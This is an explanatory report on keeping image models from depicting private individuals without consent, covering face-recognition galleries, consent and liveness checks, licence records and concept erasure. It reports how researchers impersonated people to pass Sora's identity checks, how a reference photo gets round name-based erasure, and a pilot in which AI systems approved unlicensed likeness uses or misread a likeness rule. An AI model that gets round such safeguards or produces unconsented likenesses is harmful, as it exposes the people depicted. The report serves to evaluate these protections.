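The best algorithms do much better. In its continuing Face Recognition Technology Evaluation, NIST tests developers' software on photographs that the developers can't see. In July 2024, an algorithm from Japan's NEC missed only 0.15% of enrolled people at a false alarm rate of 0.1%, according to ID Tech Wire's *NIST's Latest FRTE Report Shows State of the Art* (2024). The leaders have since improved. The French vendor IDEMIA Public Security (2026) reported in August that its error rate in matching visa photographs to border photographs had fallen by more than 40% since its 2025 entry.

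Ordinary products are less accurate than the leading ones. In one-to-one tests on border photographs, an algorithm from Iris ID missed 1.08% of true matches at a false match rate of one in a million, according to Biometric Update's *Iris ID debuts in NIST FRTE 1:1, ROC impresses with updated algorithm*. It ranked 112th among more than 350 algorithms. A provider that used it at this setting with a million-person gallery would be in the top row of the table above.

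A gate with a million people in its gallery and a false alarm rate of 0.1% seems technically achievable when the photographs are good. Grother tested the leading software on himself, adding his 2004 portrait to a gallery of 12 million other people and searching for it with later photographs. Ten algorithms ranked him first with a high score even when the search photograph was a profile shot from 2014. Most or all of the algorithms still failed on a few pictures.

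He expects a search with a recent leading algorithm to succeed if the person is in the gallery, the stored photograph is not too old, the new image is of adequate quality, and nobody has manipulated it. The last condition is a problem for image models, because an edited picture is manipulated by definition and a generated one was never a photograph. NIST's miss rates are therefore a poor guide to how well a gate would work on a model's output.

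The gate also doesn't measure what matters to the person, which is whether people they know would recognise them. Grother finds software far better than people at comparing strangers' faces, but thinks humans may still do better with people they know well. A picture could therefore fall below the threshold and still be recognisable to the person's sister.

Small faces cause the opposite error. In an example from the same talk, a face of only 32 by 24 pixels got a high score against the wrong person. This could easily happen with someone in the background of a holiday photograph. The gate could ignore very small faces, but then it would not protect anyone whose face appeared that small.

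### Unequal errors

An algorithm's false match rate can differ greatly between groups, which a single overall rate doesn't show. NIST tests this with good frontal portraits, comparing pairs of different people of the same sex, age group and region of birth. It sets each algorithm's threshold to give an overall false match rate of 1 in 33,000. For an Innovatrics algorithm from March 2023, Grother reports rates of about 1 in 16,000 for Polish men aged 20 to 35, about 1 in 200 for Kenyan women aged 20 or younger, and 1 in 72 for Nigerian women over 65.

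Searches of a gallery show similar gaps. In another NIST test, each algorithm ran at a threshold that produced a false alarm in about 1 in 500 searches for Eastern European women. At that setting, one algorithm gave a false alarm in about 1 in 16 searches for East Asian women. An image service with these error rates would wrongly refuse one group of users about 30 times as often as the other.

The groups most affected by false matches vary by algorithm. Most algorithms make more false matches among women, the elderly, the very young, and people from East Asia and Africa, but some Chinese algorithms have low rates for Chinese faces. NIST names under-representation in the training data as one possible cause. A provider should therefore test the algorithm it intends to use on a population that resembles its users. False matches occur mostly between people of similar background, so a gallery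 that contains many members of an affected group will produce more false matches for that group.

Misses follow a different pattern and depend heavily on photographic quality. Poor lighting can make dark-skinned people harder to recognise. Children's faces also change quickly, which causes misses as they grow up. A 2024 algorithm from Clearview AI missed 15.5% of girls and 22.3% of boys when searching ten years after they had enrolled in their early teens. A gallery that included children would therefore need new photographs much more often than a gallery of adults.

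Twins are hard to tell apart at any threshold. The software can give identical twins as high a similarity score as two photographs of one person. About 0.7% of people in the United States are identical twins, so if a million Americans enrolled, some 7,000 would have an identical twin, whom the gate would probably block as well. Another 2.4% are fraternal twins. Fraternal twins of the same sex and other siblings also produce unusually high scores, though less reliably.

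Human review only partly solves these problems. People may outperform software on twins and siblings, given good pictures, but they are poor at comparing unfamiliar faces, especially when tired or rushed. Reviewers would also have to look at private photographs of users who had done nothing wrong. In December 2023, the US Federal Trade Commission banned the pharmacy chain Rite Aid from using face recognition for five years, after finding that the system it used to alert staff to suspected shoplifters had produced thousands of false matches.

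### The galleries that exist

YouTube has the best-documented gallery for detecting synthetic likenesses. Adults who own or manage a channel can enrol by supplying a government ID and a short video of their face. According to YouTube's help page, the system then scans each new upload once and shows them possible matches. It doesn't scan older videos. It sometimes returns genuine footage, because recognising a face doesn't establish that AI produced or altered the video.

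At first, the enrolled person could only ask YouTube to remove a video, and the company could decline, for example because the video was satire. Since August 2026, a match can also become a claim that blocks the video completely, according to *Likeness detection* (Rijo, 2026). The uploader can dispute the claim on grounds such as consent, public interest or the absence of AI alteration.

YouTube first offered its likeness detection tool to celebrities and prominent creators. It then expanded the tool to members of its revenue-sharing programme, who number roughly 4 million according to MediaPost's *YouTube Rolls Out Likeness Detection To All Creators Over 18*, and in March 2026 to a pilot group of politicians and journalists. In May, it started opening the tool to all adult creators, as PPC Land's *YouTube's AI face shield now covers every creator 18 and over* reported. A private individual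 with a channel can therefore now enrol, although the tool is still experimental and unavailable in some countries.

TikTok was also testing a likeness detection tool for creators in July 2026, according to *After YouTube, TikTok is testing its own AI likeness detection tool* (Priyadarshini, 2026). *TikTok introduces new AI detection tool to combat deepfakes* (Kitson, 2026) describes a tool that TikTok introduced in November for politicians and government officials, who verify their identity through an outside company.

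There is little public evidence of how accurate these tools are. YouTube acknowledges on its help page that its system can miss altered videos, but gives no error rates. Axios' *YouTube expands deepfake detection tool to politicians and journalists* (2026) reports that, according to the company, creators flagged relatively few videos for removal. That could mean that most matches were harmless, but it doesn't show how many fakes the system missed.

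These tools also work only when someone uploads a video to the platform. They don't stop an image model from making the picture, and they can't find a copy in a private chat.

Less is known about any face galleries that image-generator companies keep. OpenAI's 2025 addendum for GPT-4o said that public figures could opt out of being depicted, but didn't say whether the company would enforce this by checking names, faces or both. It didn't offer private individuals the same option.

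### Refusing every realistic face

A provider can avoid the gallery by rejecting any upload that contains a realistic face. This requires face detection but not recognition, because the software only has to tell whether a face is present. The provider stores no embeddings, and the number of people it protects doesn't affect its error rate. The rule covers film stars and people who have never heard of the service equally well.

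OpenAI used this approach when it opened its image generator DALL·E 2 to a wider public in 2022. The service rejected uploads with realistic faces until September of that year. OpenAI's Sora 2 video app similarly launched in 2025 with a block on photographs of realistic people, and only later began to rely on users' attestations of consent.

Providers understandably relax the rule. If one portrait edit in a thousand is harmful, the same made-up proportion as before, a total ban refuses 999 harmless edits, such as retouching wedding pictures or trying on a new haircut, for each harmful one. A recognition gate with a 0.1% false alarm rate would refuse only about one harmless edit in a thousand, but it would protect only people who had enrolled.

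A ban on uploading photos of faces doesn't stop a model from depicting people whose names it has learned. Extending the ban to faces in outputs would prevent this, but it would also block every realistic picture of an invented person. Face detectors make mistakes, and a person can be recognisable from a tattoo, their clothes or their living room even when no face is visible.

### Limits on biometric galleries

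The EU's General Data Protection Regulation puts biometric data in a special category when an organisation processes it to identify someone uniquely. This category includes a face embedding used for recognition, but not an ordinary photograph by itself. Organisations may process such data only under specific exceptions, and explicit consent is the most obvious one for an opt-out list.

Consent from the people on the list may not be enough, because the gate also has to scan everyone else. The European Data Protection Board, which brings together the EU's national privacy regulators, considered the similar case of a hotel that uses cameras to recognise VIP guests who have agreed to it. The board concluded in its guidelines on video devices that this would be unlawful unless all the other guests the cameras scanned had also consented.

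YouTube instead relies on consent for enrolled creators and on "legitimate interests" for everyone else in the videos. Under EU law, legitimate interests can justify processing ordinary personal data but not special-category data. YouTube's argument presumably depends on its statement that the system can't identify people who haven't enrolled and immediately discards their data. The hotel example suggests that European regulators might not accept this argument.

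A provider also can't solve the coverage problem by collecting faces from the internet. Since February 2025, the EU's AI Act has prohibited AI systems that create or expand face recognition databases through untargeted scraping of online images or security camera footage.

The best-known American law on biometric data is Illinois's Biometric Information Privacy Act of 2008. A company must give written notice and obtain a written release before it collects a scan of someone's face geometry. People can sue for $1,000 over a negligent violation and $5,000 over an intentional or reckless one. A 2024 amendment limits each person to one recovery for repeated collection by the same method, but the total could still be very large for a service with millions of users.

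The same law requires companies to destroy biometric data once it has served its purpose, or within three years of the person's last interaction with the company, whichever comes first. YouTube likewise keeps likeness data for up to three years after the person last signed in. These limits are sensible privacy protection, but they mean someone who joins an opt-out list and forgets about it may eventually drop off.

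American courts have been more lenient about scanning people who aren't enrolled. In *Zellmer v. Meta* (2024), a man without a Facebook account sued because the site had scanned his face in photographs his friends uploaded. A federal appeals court ruled against him, finding that the temporary numerical "face signatures" could not identify him and therefore fell outside the Illinois law. The operator of a gate that discards unmatched embeddings at once could make the same argument, although the decision doesn't bind the Illinois state courts.

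### Matching without revealing the template

People might be more willing to enrol if the services that check pictures never received their face embeddings. *Soft Redaction of Image Provenance via Zero-Knowledge Proofs* (Awan and Collomosse, 2026) proposes a method for this using zero-knowledge proofs, which let one party prove a statement about data to another without revealing the data.

Suppose that a registry holds a person's embedding $q$, and that a service computes an embedding $v$ from a new picture. The registry proves that

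$$\|q-v\|_2 \le R$$

where $R$ is the recognition threshold. The service learns that the picture matches the registered person but doesn't receive $q$. Because both embeddings have length 1, this is equivalent to a test of cosine similarity, with $\|q-v\|^2 = 2-2\cos(q,v)$. The calculation needs only subtraction, squaring and addition, so it suits this kind of proof well.

The researchers tested the method in August with five recognition networks, each producing embeddings of 512 numbers. On a laptop, a proof took about 6.7 seconds to create and 0.3 seconds to verify. Those times would be acceptable for the proposal's purpose, which is to check whether a picture shows one particular person who has registered terms for the use of their likeness.

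This method would not yet work for screening pictures. Each proof covers a single registered person, and Awan and Collomosse list proofs about membership of a whole set as future work. Checking one face against a million people would take the same laptop 78 days. More computers would shorten that time, but the service would have to repeat the check for every face in every picture.

The recognition accuracy in the experiment was also far too low for a large gallery. At thresholds where false matches and misses were equally common, the error rates ranged from 1.18% to 10.22%. Even at the lowest rate, about 70% of strangers would falsely match someone in a gallery of just 100 people. The researchers skipped an alignment step that such networks usually rely on, which probably explains some of the errors. A better network or a stricter threshold would work within the same proof, so the accuracy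 is easier to improve than the amount of computation required.

The method's privacy protection is also limited. Whoever creates the proof still needs the registered embedding, so somebody has to hold it securely and meet the legal requirements for consent. The method does not hide the new picture's embedding. A match shows the service that the person is on the list and gives it an embedding it knows is close to the registered one.

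### Who could still be depicted

Even a face recognition check that never missed an enrolled face would leave nearly all private individuals unprotected, because they would not be in its gallery. Enrolling with one provider would not stop another provider's model from depicting them unless the two shared their galleries, which would spread the biometric data further. No gallery can constrain an open-weight model, because the user decides whether to run the check.

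The software would miss some pictures of enrolled people that their friends would recognise. If the provider lowered the matching threshold to catch more of these, it would also block more pictures of people who are not enrolled, and these errors would affect some groups more than others.

Teenagers are especially hard to protect this way. Sexual deepfakes already circulate in schools, but YouTube's tool excludes anyone under 18, and a teenager's face changes faster than an adult's. If a pupil uploads a class photograph to an image editor, the classmates in it are unlikely to be in any gallery, so the software will treat their faces like any other stranger's.

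## How can a service tell whether the person in a photograph has consented?

A service that can't keep everyone's objections on file could instead ask for evidence that the person in the picture has agreed, but the picture itself can't provide that evidence. A smile shows at most that the person was happy to pose. People give consent to somebody for some purpose and can later withdraw it, and none of this changes the pixels. If a woman lets her sister put her holiday portrait into an invented scene and then changes her mind, the file stays the same.

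Even a more capable model would need information from outside the picture and the request to tell whether the person has consented. Suppose that 95 out of 100 people who upload a certain kind of portrait with a certain harmless request have permission (an invented figure). A service with only the portrait and the request can accept all 100 and be wrong five times, or refuse all 100 and be wrong 95 times. Companies and researchers have tried four substitutes for knowing whether the person consented.

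| Substitute | What the service has to go on | If the person does nothing |
|---|---|---|
| User's declaration | The uploader's word | The uploader decides |
| Opt-out default | A setting that the person hasn't changed | Others can depict them |
| Liveness check | A recording that ties a face to an account | The service refuses, if it blocks everyone who hasn't enrolled |
| Licence record | A record of who agreed to which use, and until when | The service refuses or asks for proof |

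### Taking the user's word

The simplest of these methods is to ask the user to declare that the person has consented. From March 2026, OpenAI's Sora video app required this declaration for photographs of family and friends. It reminds honest users to ask first and gives the company grounds to act against an account if the statement is false, but it does not stop users who are willing to lie.

Besides relying on the declaration, OpenAI says it applied stricter content rules to videos made from such photographs than to videos of people who had enrolled their own faces. The rules were stricter still for children and young-looking people. This seems a sensible response to weak evidence of consent, although it limits only what the video can show.

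Verifying users' identities would make it riskier to lie about consent. Fred Heiding, a Harvard researcher interviewed in *OpenAI's Sora Underscores the Growing Threat of Deepfakes* (Ostrovsky, 2025), considers this promising because it would let authorities trace illegal behaviour, but he points out that users would lose their anonymity. The service would know who declared that the person in the photograph had consented, but the declaration could still be false.

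### Three days of Muse Image

Meta tried an opt-out default in July 2026, when it released its image model Muse Image. Users of the Meta AI app could mention a public Instagram account in a request, and the system would generate an image from that account's public photographs. Meta later deleted the passage describing this feature from its announcement, but MacRumors' *Meta's New AI Image Tool Can Use Your Public Instagram Photos* (2026) preserves it.

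A user usually has to find a photograph of a private individual before an image model can depict them, which helps protect that person. The Muse Image feature removed this obstacle by requiring only a username.

Meta included adults' public accounts by default and left out private ones. An account holder could opt out with two switches, one for posts and one for reels, in Instagram's "Sharing and reuse" settings. MacRumors warned that Meta was still rolling out the switches, so some people might not see them yet. Instagram didn't notify people when someone used their content to make an AI image. Android Authority noted that opting out didn't delete existing AI images, even if the person also made the account private.

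The consumer group Public Citizen objected that Meta had enrolled people quietly and hidden the opt-out. Its AI policy director, J.B. Branch, argued in Common Dreams that "very little remains off limits" if posting a public photograph is enough to let AI reuse someone's face. The talent agency CAA demanded "clear, documented consent" before any third party used a person's likeness. The actors' union SAG-AFTRA told its members and all other Instagram users to opt out. It called anything less than a "clear and conspicuous opt-in" unacceptable, according to Bueno Rebolledo and Dey in *Meta scraps AI image feature days after launch following privacy backlash*.

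Meta first defended the feature by pointing to its content filters. This didn't answer the critics, because a filter could catch every prohibited picture and still let a stranger put someone into a scene without their consent. Alexandr Wang, who runs Meta's AI laboratory, told Axios that the company was "being thoughtful" about what to do next.

Meta withdrew the feature on 10 July, three days after the launch. In an update to *Introducing Muse Image* (2026), Meta said it had wanted to offer a useful creative tool and give people control over whether others could reference their public content. It added, "We've heard the feedback that this feature missed the mark". Meta gave public reaction as its reason and didn't say that the default itself had been wrong.

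The critics had the better argument, because an unchanged setting is very weak evidence of consent. The person may approve, may never have opened that menu, or may have stopped using Instagram years ago, and the service can't tell which. Few people can have made a deliberate choice about a feature that was days old.

After Meta's withdrawal, users could no longer use account names, but they could still use photographs. Meta's *Introducing Muse Image and Muse Video* (2026) describes a model that combines several reference images, including pictures of people, so someone with a photograph of a neighbour doesn't need the neighbour's username.

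### Enrolling a face in Sora

Sora originally used a much stricter system. OpenAI's *Sora 2 System Card* (2025) describes how, at launch on 30 September 2025, the app blocked videos of real people unless they had enrolled through a feature called "cameo" (later "characters"). This protected people who had never heard of Sora by default, which an opt-out list can't do.

To enrol, a person made a short video and audio recording in the app. Colman reports in *How We Bypassed Sora 2's Identity Safeguards in Under 24 Hours* that the app asked for specific actions, such as turning the head or saying numbers, and for a spoken statement that the person wasn't impersonating anyone. This liveness check is meant to establish that a real person is in front of the camera, so that nobody can enrol a face from an old photograph or recording.

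The enrolled person then chose whether to keep the likeness to themselves, share it with friends or open it to every Sora user, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025). OpenAI's *Launching Sora responsibly* (2025) adds that they could revoke access at any time, and could see and delete any video that featured them, including other users' drafts. Instagram users had no similar way to see images of themselves that others made with Muse Image.

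The content filters still applied after a person enrolled. In OpenAI's adversarial tests, the output checks stopped 98.4% of the prohibited nude or sexual videos that used a person's likeness.

The system depended on enrolment, because anyone who could pass as another person could consent for them. Reality Defender, which sells deepfake detection, reported that its staff had done this within 24 hours by impersonating chief executives and entertainers. It said every attempt succeeded, although Colman, who runs the company, doesn't say how many they made. He told Ostrovsky that "any smart 10th grader" could work out the tools. OpenAI replied that the researchers had built a "sophisticated deepfake system" and that it was continually strengthening the app.

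Reality Defender had an obvious commercial interest in this result and reported that its own product caught every fake. However, OpenAI didn't dispute in its reply that the impersonations had worked. The test doesn't show how easily someone could impersonate a private individual. There is usually less public footage of them, though a former partner may have plenty. But Colman also describes a check of new faces against a database of protected people, which failed too. A private individual is unlikely to be in such a database, so the liveness check would have been their main protection against an impostor.

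OpenAI no longer offers Sora's verified likenesses. Axios' *OpenAI to discontinue Sora video app* (2026) reported on 24 March that the company was closing Sora to narrow its focus and save computing power, and didn't mention impersonation as a reason. The app and website closed on 26 April, and OpenAI's *What to know about the Sora discontinuation* gave 24 September as the closing date for the API.

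In February 2026, the Chinese company ByteDance stopped users of its Jimeng app from using realistic pictures of people as references for its Seedance 2.0 video model. TechNode's *ByteDance suspends Seedance 2.0 feature that turns facial photos into personal voices* (2026) reports that people also had to record their own face and voice before creating a digital avatar.

ByteDance has since added a way to use real people in Seedance through partner software. ComfyUI's *Seedance 2.0 Real Human* describes a one-time liveness check, after which the system compares any later photograph with the person who passed the check. Because the system compares each photograph with one known face instead of searching a gallery, the error rate doesn't rise as more people enrol. The same check could work for an image editor.

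### A licence for each use

Even a genuine enrolment doesn't show which uses the person agreed to. Someone might accept a portrait in a conference programme but object to appearing in a skincare advertisement. A licence record can be used to distinguish permitted uses from others if the service checks it every time someone asks to use the likeness.

*Consent as Continuing Governance* (Ren, 2026) reports a pilot test of whether current AI systems can apply such records. The pilot took place in late November and used the web versions of ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude, Qwen and Kimi. Ren was the only subject and had consented to the test. In each of 1,014 runs, the system received a picture of Ren, a request from a fictional company's marketing team, and a few lines of text about the licence. Depending on the run, the record showed that Ren had granted permission, refused it, withdrawn it or granted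 it only for another purpose. In other runs the record was missing, and some of these included a claim that Ren had agreed verbally.

In most runs, the prompt included the rule that any use of a real person's likeness required a valid authorisation for that purpose at that time. The system had to allow the request, block it or ask for verification. In the core block of runs, the five systems allowed all 60 authorised requests and none of the 300 unauthorised ones. The 300 were 100 combinations run three times each, so they are weaker evidence than 300 different requests. Still, the systems made no mistakes when permission had been withdrawn or had been given for another purpose, cases that a one-off enrolment would not catch.

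When the record was missing or the company claimed verbal permission, ChatGPT asked for verification in 23 of 24 runs, while Kimi asked in only five and blocked the rest. Both responses prevent the use, but asking for verification gives an honest user a way to obtain consent.

Ren also ran a version without the rule, in which the systems saw the licence record and had to write a caption and a brief for an image generator. They fulfilled 12 of 75 unauthorised requests. ChatGPT fulfilled nine of these, each time warning about the licence but writing the material anyway. No system complied when Ren had refused or withdrawn permission. The 12 cases involved a missing record, a verbal claim or permission for something else. A service would find no record for most private individuals, because they have never licensed their likeness or recorded a refusal.

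Most surprisingly, the systems wrongly approved more requests when Ren supplied provenance metadata, the record of how an image was made, as text. With the rule in place and no licence on record, they wrongly approved 0 of 29 requests without the metadata and 5 of 30 with it. When the text also named the company as the copyright holder of the image file, they wrongly approved 8 of 30.

All 13 wrongful approvals involved a portrait of Ren that was AI-generated and labelled as such in its provenance record. In every case, the system's reasoning was that the rule didn't apply because an AI-generated image didn't show a real person. But Ren was recognisable in the portrait. The rise from 0 of 29 to 5 of 30 could be chance (a gap that large would occur about one time in 20 if the information made no difference), but the identical reasoning makes the effect more convincing. Ren recommends that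 likeness policies explicitly cover AI-generated and edited pictures of identifiable people.

A recorded refusal prevented this mistake in all 30 runs that tested it. Ren also reports that provenance had a larger effect when the rule was absent. In that condition, the systems fulfilled 16 of 30 requests with provenance and 4 of 15 without provenance. That comparison is misleading because all 15 requests without provenance used the camera photograph. For that photograph, the systems fulfilled 6 of 15 requests with provenance, two more than without it.

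The pilot had one subject, so it can show that this failure happens but not how common it is. It also tested written decisions and briefs. No system had to produce or withhold a picture, so an image service might behave differently.

The licence text also arrived in the same message as the request. In a real service, a dishonest user could write a favourable record, so the service would have to fetch the record from a trusted registry. It would first need to identify the person in the picture, which raises the same problems as searching a gallery. In two of Ren's runs, Gemini named an unrelated public figure as the person in the AI-generated portrait, though it blocked both requests.

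### What consent checks miss

Users can lie about consent in any system that relies on their word. A liveness check doesn't rule out pressure, because a controlling partner could make someone enrol and the recording would look the same as a willing one.

Group photographs are harder, because one account holder can't consent for everyone in the picture. Public Instagram accounts contain photographs of friends, colleagues and children, who couldn't opt out of Muse Image through someone else's settings. A service could require every face in an upload to belong to an enrolled person, but this would block most group photographs. If each person had an independent 50% chance of being enrolled, a photograph of five people would pass only about 3% of the time.

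Withdrawing consent can stop future pictures, but it can't recall copies people have already downloaded. Friends often can't complain on the person's behalf. Meta's *Report a photo or video that violates your privacy* tells people to report a picture of someone else only if it shows their own child under 13 or someone they legally represent.

People without an account have no setting to change and no list of videos to review. A service that refuses every face it hasn't verified protects them best, but only while the provider keeps that rule. OpenAI relaxed its rule for Sora after less than six months.

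## Can a model be made to forget a person?

Filters, face recognition and consent checks all have to work every time someone requests an image. A developer could instead change the model once so that it no longer depicts a particular person. In this approach, called concept erasure, researchers alter a trained model's parameters to remove one person, object or style, and try to leave everything else unchanged. Papers about faces often call it unlearning. Retraining the model without the person's pictures would be more thorough, but far too expensive to repeat for every removal request.

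### Steering away from a name

*Erasing Concepts from Diffusion Models* (Gandikota, Materzyńska et al., 2023) introduced the best-known early method, Erased Stable Diffusion (ESD). ESD needs only the name of the thing to erase, and no photographs.

Let $c$ be the text embedding of a person's name, and $p(x)$ the probability that the original model produces image $x$. ESD aims for a new model in which an image becomes less likely the more strongly it suggests the name:

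$$p_{\text{new}}(x) \propto \frac{p(x)}{p(c \mid x)^{\eta}}$$

The number $\eta$ sets the strength of the erasure. Bayes' rule gives $p(c \mid x) = p(x \mid c)\,p(c)/p(x)$. Taking logarithms and then the gradient with respect to the image removes $p(c)$, which is the same for every image:

$$\nabla \log p_{\text{new}}(x) = \nabla \log p(x) - \eta\,[\nabla \log p(x \mid c) - \nabla \log p(x)]$$

A diffusion model's noise prediction is approximately this kind of gradient, multiplied by a negative number that depends only on the noise level $t$. Replacing each gradient with the matching noise prediction gives the training target:

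$$\epsilon(x,t) - \eta\,[\epsilon(x,c,t) - \epsilon(x,t)]$$

Here $x$ is the noisy image, $\epsilon(x,t)$ is the prediction without text, and $\epsilon(x,c,t)$ is the prediction with the name. The bracket is the difference the name makes, and the target subtracts it. Suppose the model predicts 0.2 for one pixel without the name and 0.5 with it. With $\eta = 1$, the target is 0.2 − 0.3 = −0.1, which is on the opposite side of the no-text prediction from 0.5.

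A frozen copy of the original model computes a target prediction for the person's name. A second copy is trained to give that prediction whenever it receives the name, which steers the image away from the person's face.

The subtraction doesn't specify what should appear instead. *All but One* (2023) reports that ESD tended to replace an erased concept with something completely unrelated and also disturbed pictures of other things.

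### Many people in one edit

In Stable Diffusion, the words of a prompt influence the picture through cross-attention layers. Each layer multiplies a token's vector by two matrices to produce a key, which determines which parts of the picture respond to the token, and a value, which determines what the token contributes to those parts. If a name produced the same key and value as the phrase "a person", the layer could not distinguish them.

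Unified Concept Editing (UCE), which some of the same researchers published in 2024, calculates new matrices directly instead of training them. For an old matrix $W$, it finds the new matrix $W'$ that minimises

$$\sum_{i \in E} \|W'c_i - W a_i\|^2 + \sum_{j \in P} \|W'c_j - W c_j\|^2$$

The first sum covers the names to erase, $c_i$, each paired with a harmless replacement $a_i$. The second covers the words to preserve, $c_j$. This is an ordinary least-squares problem with an exact solution:

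$$W' = W\Big(\sum_{i \in E} a_i c_i^{\top} + \sum_{j \in P} c_j c_j^{\top}\Big)\Big(\sum_{i \in E} c_i c_i^{\top} + \sum_{j \in P} c_j c_j^{\top}\Big)^{-1}$$

UCE's original experiments mainly covered art styles, unsafe content and social bias. Later researchers tried it on people, and the comparison in *TEA* (2026) includes a version with ten celebrities erased at once.

MACE (mass concept erasure), also from 2024, erased up to 100 celebrities at once. It starts with a closed-form edit similar to UCE's, because the text encoder spreads information about a name to the words around it. It then trains a small LoRA for each person and merges the LoRAs in a second calculation.

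One advantage of editing these matrices over blocking a list of names is that an edit for "Thandie Newton" should largely cover "Thandiwe Newton" too, because their embeddings are so similar. But *Unlearning the Unpromptable* (Lee, Lee et al., 2026) points out that many hosted services already screen prompts, which reduces the need to erase names from their models.

### Erasure in newer models

ESD, UCE and MACE were designed for early versions of Stable Diffusion. *Localized Concept Erasure in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models via High-Level Representation Misdirection* (2026) explains that they don't transfer directly to Stable Diffusion 3 or FLUX.1 because these newer models have no separate cross-attention layers for text and use two kinds of text encoder.

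Researchers have since built replacements. *EraseAnything++* (2026) covers FLUX.1 and a video model. *Gaussian Core LoRA* (2026) adapts its add-on to the FLUX layers where text and image tokens mix, and in its celebrity test it erases 50 people while trying to preserve 50 others. *Closed Form Concept Erasure via Double Projections* (Zhang, 2026) calculates an edit in seconds without training and tests it on objects and styles in several models, including FLUX.

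In June 2026, *GEM* reported experiments on FLUX with Albert Einstein and Angela Merkel as the people to erase. In its main result, a detector found the erased person in two of 100 pictures and still recognised Nelson Mandela, Hillary Clinton and Barack Obama 90% of the time on average. An adapted version of ESD kept 82.7% of the recognitions of these three. Another method, EraseFlow, removed its target completely but kept only 30.7%.

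These are good results for a handful of extremely famous people. Few others would be worth testing, because for most people there is little to erase. In Alper and colleagues' experiments, FLUX often failed to draw even a fairly well-known actress from her name.

Developers often distil a slow model into a faster one that needs only two to eight rounds of denoising. Patel, Fang and colleagues (2026) warn in *Enabling Preference-driven Unlearning in Few-step Distilled Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* that an erasure in the slow model may not survive distillation, and that traces of the unwanted concept can even become stronger. Their method erases the concept directly from the fast model in about 15 minutes on one graphics card, whereas distilling again would take at least 32 hours of computing on a more powerful card.

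### How researchers check that a face has gone

Many studies test erasure with a celebrity detector, a classifier for identifying famous people in pictures. They count how often it still recognises the erased person, and how often it recognises other celebrities the model should still be able to depict. The second count matters because faces share so much structure that erasing one can affect others. In a video test in *EraseSAE* (2026), an older method cut detections of Donald Trump to 3%, but the detector then recognised the other celebrities only 52.1% of the time.

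Counting how often the person is recognised can make an erasure look better than it is. *TEA* notes that a picture with no face counts as "not recognised", so a method could get a perfect score by producing pictures without faces. Reporting how many pictures contain a face addresses this problem. UCE did well on this check, with faces in more than 98% of its pictures of erased celebrities.

Other studies replace the detector with a more general measure, but these also have limits. *Erasing Without Collateral Damage* (2026) scores how well pictures match the name "Bruce Lee" and reports 18.42 for its method, compared with 20.67 for an earlier one. The lower score indicates a weaker association with the name, but a fan might still recognise him. *Unlearn in Context* (2026) erased ten celebrities at once and had a vision-language model rate the resemblance. This tests more directly whether a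 person is still recognisable, but the ratings depend on how accurately the model can recognise those faces.

Face embeddings work for anyone, famous or not, if researchers have a photograph to compare against. Studies of face erasure therefore report the cosine similarity between the embeddings of the output and those of the person's real photographs. *Rethinking Machine Unlearning in Image Generation Models* (Liu, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) argues that the usual metrics, including task-specific detectors, can't accurately measure the effect of an erasure.

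### What celebrity tests leave out

Researchers have good reason to test erasure on celebrities. If a model can't draw someone from their name before erasure, its failure to do so afterwards is not evidence that the erasure worked. Most private individuals appear in far fewer training images than it takes for a model to start imitating a person.

A perfect score on a celebrity benchmark is weak evidence that a method works for private people. A developer could run ESD on a schoolteacher's name, generate 100 pictures without her face and report complete success, even though the original model wouldn't have produced her face either.

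Erasing a private person might have worse side effects than erasing a celebrity. "Angela Merkel" refers almost entirely to one woman, but thousands of people may share a schoolteacher's name. An edit that steered the model away from that name would change how it responds to prompts naming any of them, and possibly a celebrity with a similar name. None of these studies measured this effect.

A private person's face could also be in the training data without their name, and then an erasure method that works through prompts has nothing to act on. Lee and colleagues study this problem with a model that generates celebrity faces at random and accepts no text at all. They take the photograph to be forgotten, $x^f$, and edit it into a similar picture of somebody else, $x^s$. They then add noise to the original to get $x^f_t$ and train the model to predict

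$$\epsilon' = \frac{x^f_t - \sqrt{a_t}\,x^s}{\sqrt{1-a_t}}$$

This is the noise that would be present if the clean picture had been the edited one, so the model learns to turn a noisy version of the photograph into a picture of somebody else. Training also includes other faces so that the model continues to draw them correctly.

To test the result, the researchers partly obscured the photograph with noise, had the model restore it, and used a copy-detection score to compare the outputs from before and after the erasure. A score below 0.4 counts as forgotten. The method scored 0.19 for one photograph and 0.21 when it erased four celebrities one after another.

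The test shows that the model no longer restores particular pictures. This would be useful for someone whose viral photograph a model had memorised, but it doesn't show that the model would fail to restore a different photograph of the same person.

### A photograph brings the face back

Erasing a name changes what the model does when it receives that name. A user with a reference image can avoid the edit by writing "this woman" instead. This works because a specific face reaches the output mostly from the photograph's pixels, as Ge and colleagues found in experiments on FLUX.2.

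Cancino Estrada, Díaz Lupone and colleagues (2026), in *PIU*, tested how well name-based methods adapt to a generator whose main input is a face. Their generator, Arc2Face, takes a face embedding and produces new pictures of the same person. They erased 50 people one at a time, starting from the original model each time, and tested with photographs they had not used in the erasure.

Before erasure, the average similarity between the output and the real person was 0.78. An adapted version of UCE reduced it only to 0.59. PIU, the researchers' own method, reduced it to 0.31, while similarity for other people fell only from 0.75 to 0.72.

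PIU uses a modified version of the ESD target:

$$\epsilon(x,t,c_a) - \eta\,[\epsilon(x,t,c_f) - \epsilon(x,t,c_a)]$$

Here $c_f$ is the face to forget and $c_a$ is an "anchor", someone else's face. ESD steers relative to the prediction without any text, but in Arc2Face even an empty input produces a generic face, and steering towards it damages other features of the picture. In a smaller experiment with ten people, training the model only to draw the anchor left a similarity of 0.56 to the original person, and adding the subtraction reduced it to 0.30.

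The anchor in these experiments is another person from the dataset. A user who tries to make a humiliating picture of one person could therefore get a picture resembling somebody else who never agreed to be a substitute. A provider should use an invented face as the anchor instead.

### Replacing the face inside the generator

GUIDE (2024) was the first method designed to remove a person's identity from a face generator using a single photograph. It works on a generative adversarial network (GAN), an older type of image model. An encoder converts the photograph into a latent code, a compact description from which the GAN redraws the face. GUIDE retrains the GAN so that the person's code produces something close to the average face.

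Testing this properly takes more than one photograph of the person, because a user could have a different one. *LEGATO* (2026), which sets out the same task, therefore includes a test on other pictures.

GUIDE performs poorly when there are many requests to erase people. *SUGAR* (Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) compared it with a method that gives each erased person their own substitute face. This method also limits how much it changes the parameters that matter most for similar faces, because erasing a person does the most damage to images of people whose latent codes are close to that person's.

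The table shows how much the faces of people who had not been erased still resembled the originals. The comparison used faces from the GAN's training data.

| People erased | GUIDE | SUGAR |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.33 | 0.57 |
| 5 | 0.22 | 0.55 |
| 20 | 0.12 | 0.45 |
| 50 | 0.01 | 0.36 |

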